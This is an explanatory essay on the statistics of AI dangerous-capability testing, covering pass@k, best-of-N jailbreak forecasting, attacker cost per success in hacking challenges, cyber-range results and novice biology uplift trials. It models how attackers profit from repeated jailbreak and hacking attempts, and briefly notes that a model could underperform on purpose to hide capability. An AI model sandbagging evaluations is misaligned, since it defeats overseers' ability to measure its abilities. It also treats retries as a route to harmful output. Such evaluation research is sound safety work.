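Evaluators usually report an average success rate over many tasks, but putting that average into the formula for pass@k can overestimate how many tasks a model will solve. Suppose a model solves one task in 10% of its runs and never solves nine others, so that its average success rate is 1%. For 100 runs at each task, the formula gives 63% of tasks solved. The model will almost certainly solve the one task and no others, so the right figure is 10%, and more runs won't raise it.

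*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves in general that using the average success rate overstates the share of tasks that repeated runs will solve. Repeat successes on easy tasks don't increase that share, but a calculation based on the average treats them as if they were spread over the hard tasks too.

This happens even when no task is impossible. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is 50%, and the formula predicts that nine runs will leave 0.2% of tasks unsolved. The actual unsolved share after k runs is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine runs.

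Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real results in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They studied models solving 128 mathematics problems, and attempts to jailbreak several well-known models, that is, to make them answer requests they would normally refuse. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, by the same percentage with each extra attempt. Averaged over all the problems, it followed a power law, shrinking by the same percentage only each time the number of attempts doubled. A small number of very hard problems caused the difference. Llama 3 8B was an exception because none of its prompts were very hard, and repeated attempts succeeded on all of them.

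Many runs on a few tasks can also make results look more precise than they are. UK AISI points out that evaluation results are nested, with runs grouped by task and tasks grouped by subject area, and that analyses that ignore this can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. A hundred runs at each of ten hacking challenges provide good evidence about those challenges, but cover only ten examples of hacking.

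### Forecasting from a small number of runs

If the spread of difficulty determines what repetition achieves, testers can estimate that spread from a few runs of each task and use it to predict the results of many more. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this for attackers who keep trying a jailbreak until it works. If F(n) is the share of harmful requests on which n attempts have all failed, their estimate for a larger number N is:

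F(N) ≈ F(n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many very hard requests there are, and a low α means that the failure rate falls slowly as attackers make more attempts. Suppose that α is 0.4 and attackers have failed on 40% of requests after 100 attempts at each. After 1,000 attempts, they should still fail on about 16%. If all the requests had been equally hard, they would fail on 0.4^10, or about 0.01%.

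Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by about 12 points. They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

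Kazdan and colleagues make similar forecasts but improve them by giving more of the runs to the hardest tasks, because results on easy tasks are almost no help in predicting what a thousand attempts would achieve. Both groups describe the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that rules out a success rate of exactly zero, so their forecasts imply that a model will eventually solve every task. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows why a limited number of runs generally can't confirm this, using two sets of tasks with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between attempts. Repeated attempts eventually solve every task in one set but never more than 53% of the tasks in the other.

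*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, addresses a different problem, which is that a model in public use receives a huge variety of prompts and most of the danger may come from a few of them. The researchers measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a harmful answer, then extended the trend among the ten riskiest to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

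A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, Jones and colleagues' estimates were within that margin 72% of the time, and they underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring whether a whole answer would help someone. They also assume that the larger set contains the same kinds of prompt as the smaller one, which might not be true if someone studies the model's refusals and adapts their prompts.

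These forecasts mostly concern how often a model complies with requests it should refuse, so they are closer to measuring a propensity than a capability. The same statistics apply to a hacking task, but testers can collect a thousand short answers far more easily than a thousand long agent runs.

### Errors in scoring

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was tried once, and gave at least one to 74% when each was tried 10,000 times. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. The researchers also developed a method that needs fewer answers. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference, and can estimate probabilities near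 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Small changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers even a very accurate judge will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Wrong flags therefore have to be much rarer than harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests from the older model Llama 2. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted every request as a success for the attacker, while a stricter one counted half.

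The same problem affects a single reported success. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the example of a system whose answers are right 1% of the time, with a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Only 48% of the accepted answers are right. If the system were right 0.1% of the time, the figure would be about 8%. So the rarer success is, the more closely evaluators need to examine the run that produced it.

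### When one success is informative

A single genuine success shows that the model's success rate on the task is above zero under those conditions. The more failures there are alongside that success, the lower the minimum rate it supports. If a model succeeds in its only run, the lower bound on its success rate is 2.5%, at 97.5% confidence. With one success in 100 runs, the bound is 0.025%, and with one in 10,000 it is 0.00025%.

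How much one success shows also depends on how easily the model could have succeeded without the capability. If the only obstacle in a task is a step with twelve possible answers, a model that guesses will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 runs, so one success is no evidence of skill. But a model has practically no chance of guessing a flag made of 16 random letters and digits in any feasible number of runs, so one correct submission is strong evidence that it found the flag, though perhaps by an unintended route.

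A single success is especially informative when it contradicts an estimate. If the chance of completing "Implement paper" were below 1 in 2,700, ten complete runs would have less than a 0.4% chance of producing a success. A tester who saw a success should suspect that the model had found a route the milestones didn't cover, as happened in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, before attributing it to luck.

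Testers who notice a success after searching through many results should be more cautious. Suppose they run a model 20 times on each of 50 tasks, and its true success rate on every task is 0.1%. They should expect about one success in the 1,000 runs. The task where it happens will show a success rate of 5%, which is 50 times the true rate. Testers can overestimate the success rate in the same way when they try many setups and report the best.

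The remedy is to run that task again and leave the original success out of the count. If the true success rate is 1%, another 300 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one more success. If it is 0.025%, the chance is only 7%. Testers can also restart the model from several points along the successful run to see which step it rarely gets past. Unlike milestones chosen in advance, these points lie on a route the model has taken.

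## A hacking challenge solved in 1.7% of runs: how often is often enough

Testers who know a model's success rate still have to decide whether it is high enough to matter. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that sells such evaluations, describes a cryptography challenge that a leading model solved in 1.7% of its runs. Irregular argues that testers should treat the challenge as "practically solved" because each run cost only $3.81.

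### The price of one success

Irregular proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeeded. If testers make n runs at an average cost of c, and s of them succeed, then:

cost per success = nc / s = c / p

The success rate, p, is s/n. The cryptography challenge cost $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success ($3.81 / 0.017). In Irregular's second example, a network challenge, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. The model solved the network challenge more often, but each success cost more than four times as much.

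The $224 is an average, and an attacker could easily pay more. Fifty-nine runs would cost about that much and give a 64% chance of at least one success. Raising the chance to 95% would take 175 runs and cost about $670.

The estimate's precision also depends on the number of runs, which Irregular doesn't state. One success in 60 runs and ten in 600 both round to 1.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success is about $43 to $9,000 in the first case and about $125 to $475 in the second.

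The cost per success also depends on when testers stop a failing run. In the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs often continued to the limit. If every success came before the run had cost $10, an attacker who abandoned each run at that point would pay about $240 per success instead of $965. Irregular says that results under a fixed limit reflect both the model's capability and an arbitrary boundary, and suggests basing the limit on what the relevant attackers can afford.

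The cost of successful runs alone is a poor guide to the cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model's successful runs were substantially cheaper than those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. That is a fair comparison of efficiency, but it leaves out the failed runs, which an attacker also has to pay for.

Prices can also change while a model stays the same. Irregular argues that if an attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, the real-world consequences have changed even if the model is no more skilful. That seems right about risk, but it means cost per success doesn't measure capability alone. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token run in one of AISI's simulated networks cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with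 DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. At those prices, DeepSeek's model would cost the same per success even if it succeeded only about 1/71 as often. Irregular recommends publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so readers can adjust for later prices.

### When another try is cheap

Irregular's argument is strongest for attackers who face few consequences when an attempt fails and who have many possible targets or can keep trying the same one. Defenders may also struggle to pick out a serious attack among failed attempts and ordinary traffic. If such an attacker made one attempt on each of 1,000 systems just like the one in the cryptography challenge, they could expect 17 successes for $3,810. But if only ten of the systems shared the challenge's weakness, the attacker would probably have no successes.

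The argument is much weaker for an attacker who wants to get into one closely watched system. Irregular acknowledges that a failed attempt there may alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or cause a political scandal. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of leading to detection, which ends the operation. The chance of succeeding before that happens is:

P(success before detection) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

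Suppose each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, and an attacker keeps trying until one succeeds or a failure ends the attack. The attacker's overall chance of success is 63% if each failure has a 1% chance of ending the attack, 26% if that chance is 5%, and about 3% if it is 50%. An attacker who gets only one attempt has a 1.7% chance, even with money for more runs.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is usually easy in hacking, because an attacker either gains access or doesn't, so the target itself does the checking. A procedure for making a toxin gives no such signal, and someone with 59 different procedures may have no idea which one works. If checking each output costs v, then the cost per success becomes:

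cost per success = (c + v) / p

If an expert charges $100 to review each output, the cost per success in Irregular's first example rises from $224 to about $6,100. If the only reliable check is a $5,000 laboratory experiment, the cost rises to about $294,000. A 1.7% success rate is therefore much less worrying for a task whose outputs are expensive to check than for a hacking task, even if the model's answers cost the same to generate.

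### At least once or every time

The chance of succeeding at least once (pass@k) and the chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) can rank the same models in opposite orders. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four recent models on harmless banking work, including 25 tasks that involved a simulated colleague. Each model attempted each task eight times, with these results:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | Tasks solved in all eight attempts |
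|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok solved the most tasks at least once but the fewest on every attempt, while GPT-6.1 Sol did the reverse. With only 25 tasks, the differences in the models' average success rates were inconclusive, so another set of tasks might produce a different ranking. But the average doesn't show whether a model solves a few tasks dependably or many tasks occasionally.

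A bank would want a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because it has to charge every customer correctly. An attacker who can retry easily needs only a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an attacker who fears detection, the relevant measure is the chance of success within the few attempts they can risk.

A high pass^k would be a poor test of whether a model has a dangerous capability. A model that breaks into a network in nine runs out of ten can clearly break in, but it would succeed in all of ten runs only 35% of the time. Consistency does matter within an operation that has many steps and no chance to retry a failed one. With twenty such steps, each 95% likely to succeed, the whole operation has only a 36% chance of success.

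### The model, the loop and the checker

A critic could reply to Irregular that a model with a 1.7% success rate solves the challenge only as part of a larger system, which also includes a loop that keeps restarting the model and something that recognises success. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability partly supports the critic, since it requires a model to succeed reliably when it tries. Irregular answers that a model may already have a capability and "express it inconsistently".

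This answer can't be right for every system that eventually succeeds. UNIFORM, the imaginary model that outputs random text, would produce a correct solution to any problem if a loop restarted it for long enough and a perfect checker examined the results, but the success would be due entirely to the checker.

One way to compare these cases is to measure how much selection the checker has to do, in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking out one success from 1/p runs takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is slightly less than six at a success rate of 1.7%. Guessing a case-sensitive flag of 16 random letters and digits would take about 95 bits. If the flag in a challenge has that form, a model that finds it in 1.7% of runs has done nearly all of the selection itself, about 89 of the 95 bits.

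A random guess at a four-digit PIN, however, is right one time in 10,000. A model that finds the PIN at that rate has shown no skill, yet at a hundredth of a cent per guess, each success would cost only $1. Because successes can be cheap without any skill, testers should also compare the model's success rate with that of a program that guesses before they count a cheap success as evidence of capability.

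When the model beats guessing by a wide margin, it matters less whether the capability belongs to the model or to the larger system. A retry loop takes only a few lines of code, and in hacking, the target's response usually shows whether an attempt worked. Anyone who has the model can build the rest of the system, so a developer deciding on safeguards should assume that attackers will build it.

It is also becoming harder to separate the model's own work from the loop, because an agent can notice a mistake and start again within a single run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests that limited each run to 2.5 million tokens. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. A longer run may do the same job as several short ones, though testers record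 it as a single success.

### Three completions in ten

AISI's larger tests use "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent must attack in many stages. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network and succeeds only if it takes over all of it.

No model had completed the range before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did so in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) then reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. In May, AISI put GPT-5.5 at three of ten and a newer version of Mythos Preview at six of ten. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are very wide:

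| Model | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These results can't show which company's model was ahead in April. They don't even clearly show that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this range than the older one. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, the average of the two results, a gap of three or more completions in either direction would still appear about 26% of the time. AISI did have other evidence of improvement. The newer version completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs, and the older version had never finished it.

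Counting steps as well as completions gives testers more information, because otherwise a run that stops at step 31 scores the same as one that stops at step 2. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. UK AISI later plotted average progress over ten runs for most models but the best attempt for some. A best attempt is closer to pass@10, so it isn't directly comparable with an average.

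An attacker might not care much how wide these intervals are. Even at a 7% success rate, ten runs would give about an even chance of at least one completion. If each run cost $85, as AISI's runs with Claude Opus did, a 30% success rate would mean about $283 per success. That is close to Irregular's $224, although a 30% success rate sounds far more alarming than 1.7%. Mythos Preview's runs may have cost more or less than $85.

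AISI concluded from three completions in ten attempts that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access. But it requires an 80% success rate when it estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can handle. Both standards are reasonable, because one complete attack is enough to show that an attack is possible, while a measure of progress over time needs a success rate that testers can estimate for every model.

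Conditions on the range were also close to those in which Irregular's argument applies best. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt wasted only computation. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Twenty-three completions in twenty-three

By December 2026, two models had succeeded in far more than three in ten runs, on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 12, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

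Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate, and eleven in eleven give 72% to 100%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because every run succeeded, these are also the median costs per success. For GPT-6.2 Astra, taking over this network typically cost less than Irregular's estimate for solving one cryptography challenge.

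Even repeated success can leave doubts. A setup error gave both models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Every run had the same head start, so more runs would not have shown how the models would do without it. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack.

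All 23 successes were against the same network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that they do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He meant reliability across many organisations, whereas AISI had measured reliability in repeated attacks on one. Even a model that always succeeded against this network could consistently fail against another.

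The result also suggests that a low success rate may not stay low for long. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the newer models succeeded in every completed run. A developer that waits for a model to succeed in most runs may have very little time left to prepare safeguards.

### What developers count and report

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Irregular found that these cards typically report success rates with little or no information about cost, and it names two exceptions. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost of all runs and of successful runs on the hacking test CyberGym. An update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's own challenges.

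OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations that inform its assessment of "Critical" cyber capability from others that it calls additional and informational. A rare success presumably has more influence on the assessment if it occurs in the first group. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold. Socket's summary of that threshold, described earlier, includes no minimum success rate, so readers can't tell from the conclusion how often a model has to succeed to meet it.

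Reports of failure need the same detail. Irregular wants developers to state how much they spent before giving up, because a challenge that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that testers abandoned after $2. After a large number of failed runs, n, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, so the cost per success is at least:

c / (3/n) = nc / 3

If every run fails, testers can be fairly confident that a success would cost at least a third of what they spent. That is about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs, but only about 67 cents after $2. Irregular nevertheless treats having no successes as a likely sign that the model lacks the capability. That is reasonable after $10,000, but after $2 the challenge might still cost less than a dollar to solve.

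## Novices in a biology laboratory: telling a model's help from chance

In the hacking tests, the model did the work. In a biology laboratory a person has to do it by hand, so testers measure uplift, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define as what a model adds beyond public tools. Researchers often express it as a ratio:

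uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it

Some beginners succeed at laboratory procedures without a model's help. If one beginner in twenty completes a procedure with a model's advice, we can't credit the model until we know how many would have succeeded without it.

### Nine people out of 153

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet on computers that blocked AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

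For eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance and with low-risk materials on five tasks that simulated parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. People could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which gives an uplift ratio of 0.79.

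| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

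Every interval includes 1, the value at which the models make no difference.

### The luck of the draw

If the models had no effect, the same nine people would have finished whichever group they were in, and random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the model group about 76% of the time. A five-to-four split, in either direction, would happen about half the time. With only nine successes, at least eight would have had to be in the model group for the result to be statistically significant.

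One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result."

Some of that luck probably lay in who was assigned to which group. If success at each core task had been independent of success at the others, multiplying the three success rates would predict that about one person per group would complete all three tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. This is partly because participants could attempt the virus task only after they had succeeded at growing cells. Some participants were probably also better at this work or more persistent. If a few unusually able beginners account for most of the completions, the result depends heavily on which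 group they were randomly assigned to.

The trial could also have missed real help. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A 90% chance of detecting that would have required roughly 440 people in each group.

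The result is more informative about very large effects. The mid-2025 models almost certainly didn't give these beginners a fivefold uplift. That would have meant about 25 completers in the model group, and the upper end of the interval for the core tasks is 2.62. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

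### An estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one analysis that allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated an 85.5% probability that the models helped.

The same analysis gives an uplift of 1.32 for the core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35), even though the model group did slightly worse on that measure. The estimate is above 1 because it uses results from the individual tasks, where many more people succeeded.

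Hong and colleagues conclude that the models helped modestly. A sceptic could object that the team designed this analysis after the main measure had produced too few successes, when it is easier to choose a method that shows an effect. However, three other versions of the analysis gave broadly similar overall estimates.

The uplift for a whole project can also differ from the uplift per task. If a project required three independent tasks and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of almost 2.9. The estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks provides no evidence that the gains multiplied in this way.

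The best evidence that models helped came from the cell-growing task. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. When Hong and colleagues included everyone, even those who dropped out, the difference narrowly missed significance. They also tested for an effect on each of four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result up to 19% of the time.

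People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence that the models helped than the same result across 22 independent steps, which would be overwhelming. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start of a task can reappear at every step after it.

### Guessing on a written test

A written test usually has no control group, so testers need another way to work out how well someone could do without the capability. On questions with four options, a person who guesses every time will get about 25% right. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

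score = k + (1 − k)/4
k = (score − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

The second line is the standard correction for guessing. By this formula, someone who scores 40% knew only 20% of the answers, and someone who scores 25% knew none. The formula assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, will score 50% on average. By the formula, they knew a third of the answers, but in fact they were never certain of any.

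A guesser averages 25% only when each question has four options and one right answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts scored 22%, which would be worse than guessing if the questions had that format. If each question instead asked whether five statements were true or false, and gave credit only when all five answers were right, a guesser would score about 3%, and 22% would be well above chance.

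Even when testers know the floor, a guesser can beat it by luck on a short test. With 20 four-option questions, a guesser gets five right on average, but sometimes gets ten or more:

P(at least 10 right) = Σ C(20, i) (1/4)^i (3/4)^(20−i), for i from 10 to 20, ≈ 1.4%

Ten right answers on one test are fairly good evidence that a model isn't just guessing, but much weaker evidence if testers have tried 50 prompts and reported the best result. If the model guessed independently each time, there would be about an even chance that at least one of the 50 scores was ten or higher. A longer test reduces this risk, because a guesser has practically no chance of getting 100 out of 200 right.

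Guessing can also make uplift look smaller. Suppose beginners know 5% of the answers without a model and 20% with one. Their knowledge has quadrupled, but by guessing on the rest of a four-option test they would score about 29% and 40%, a ratio of only 1.4. Uplift ratios from different tests are therefore hard to compare unless researchers correct them for guessing.

Beginners seem to gain more from models on computer-based tasks than in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Guessing can't explain why the laboratory trial found a much smaller benefit. Lucky guesses on the computer-based tasks would raise both groups' scores and shrink the ratio between them, and nobody completes the laboratory tasks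 by choosing among four options.

Part of the explanation may be that novices get less help from a model than it can give. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The comparison is rough because the novices may have had older models.

### When a beginner can't tell that a step worked

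A laboratory procedure, unlike a hacking target, may not show whether an attempt has worked. A mistake may not become apparent until several steps later, and a beginner may not know what a good result looks like.

Suppose a procedure has three steps, each with a one-in-five chance of working. A person who can see whether a step worked can repeat it until it does, and will need 15 attempts on average. A person who finds out only at the end, and has to start again each time, will need 125 complete tries on average. Someone who can't interpret even the final result might succeed and never know. Each attempt may also take days and use up materials, so a beginner needs advice that is right nearly every time, or help in noticing when it is wrong.

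The models in the trial often gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of its senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA assembly task, participants with models asked for their materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to ask a useful follow-up question. Over the eight weeks, participants came to think the models were helping them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

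The trial was in some ways easier than working alone. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory, and for one core task participants could submit samples daily and get results within 24 hours. A person working alone would have to arrange such tests and understand the results. The researchers also kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them, so the 6.6% completion rate isn't an estimate of how many beginners could make a dangerous virus.

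A trained scientist might notice the errors that misled these participants, and so gain more from the same model, but the trial doesn't test this. Another of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the trial directly addresses only one threat model, a novice learning laboratory skills. He adds that such trials measure the combined effect of what a model can do and how well people use it. A disappointing result may therefore mean that the participants needed more practice with the model. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

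### Models since mid-2025

The participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They got GPT-5 only after about 70% of the sessions were over. The post for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. This trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

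No newer laboratory trial of novices seems to have appeared by November 2026, and more recent studies have relied on written plans. Gupta and colleagues asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with or without a model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the plans written with a model's help contained instructions of expert quality, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. They recommend that testers set the baseline and the threshold for a material uplift before a study begins, which makes it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards.

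Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. The AI company compared the help they got from its model, Beam, with that from an existing model, Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

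The choice of baseline also limits what Reflection's trial could show. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 helps in deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. But if Beam helped novices only as much as Kimi K3, it could still help them far more than the internet alone.

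## METR's elicitation guidelines: when better testing changes the success rate

The novices in the laboratory trial may have got less help from the models than a skilled user would have. Testers can also fail to bring out everything a model can do. Suppose an agent fails every run at a hacking challenge because it keeps typing commands in a format that its software can't read. Its success rate is zero, but someone could fix the formatting problem in an afternoon, which might raise the rate to 30%.

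METR's guidelines on elicitation are meant to deal with this by measuring what a model could do with plausible further improvement, which may be well above what it does with the testers' current agent software. Such improvements include better prompts, new tools and a little extra training, all of which cost far less than training a new model. People who misuse a model can make the same improvements after its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is likewise meant for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

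### Failures that a small fix would remove

Under METR's guidelines, testers run the agent on a set of development tasks, read the records of its failures, and improve its prompts and tools. Then they measure its success rate on held-out tasks, which they did not use while making the improvements.

A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it. For example, an agent might find the flaw in a program but submit its answer in the wrong format, or give up with most of its budget unused. An agent that never finds the flaw has probably failed for real. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, that is meant to prevent spurious failures. The software prompts a model to continue if it stops early, and to finish if it is about to run out of turns.

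It isn't always obvious whether a fix is small. A prompt that reveals where the flaw is would also turn a failure into a success, but the testers would have done the hard part themselves. Held-out tasks help catch this mistake because a hint about one program is no use on another.

Testers usually run out of time before they fix every spurious failure, so the result depends on how they count the ones that remain. Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 of 100 held-out runs, has real failures in 58, and has spurious failures in 30. The plain success rate is 12%. Leaving out the spurious failures gives 12 out of 70, or 17%, which is the right estimate if those failures happened early and the agent would have done as well in those runs as in the others. If the spurious failures all happened after the agent had found the answer, fixing them would raise the rate to 42%.

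In 2024, METR had about ten days of access to OpenAI's o1 models, which was too short to resolve the models' spurious failures. Small changes to the agent software were still producing large gains, so METR couldn't put a confident upper limit on what the models could do. Reading the records of a model's runs may not be enough to identify spurious failures, since a model that underperforms on purpose could make them look real.

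### Do successes deserve the same scrutiny?

A success can also be spurious, for example if the agent found the answer online or exploited a weakness that exists only in the test. By analogy with METR's definition, a success is spurious if a small fix that makes the test more like a real target would turn the success into a failure.

Testers have some reason to scrutinise failures more closely than successes, because they are looking for dangers and underestimating a model is usually the worse mistake. But if they correct only the failures, every correction raises the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 200 runs, and fixing its spurious failures would add another 10 successes. The testers would then report a success rate of 10%. If four of the original successes came from a shortcut in the test, the correct rate is 8%.

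Checking successes also takes little work when they are rare. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 200 runs, testers can check every success by reading three records, rather than the 197 records of failure. If two of those successes are spurious, the success rate falls from 1.5% to 0.5%.

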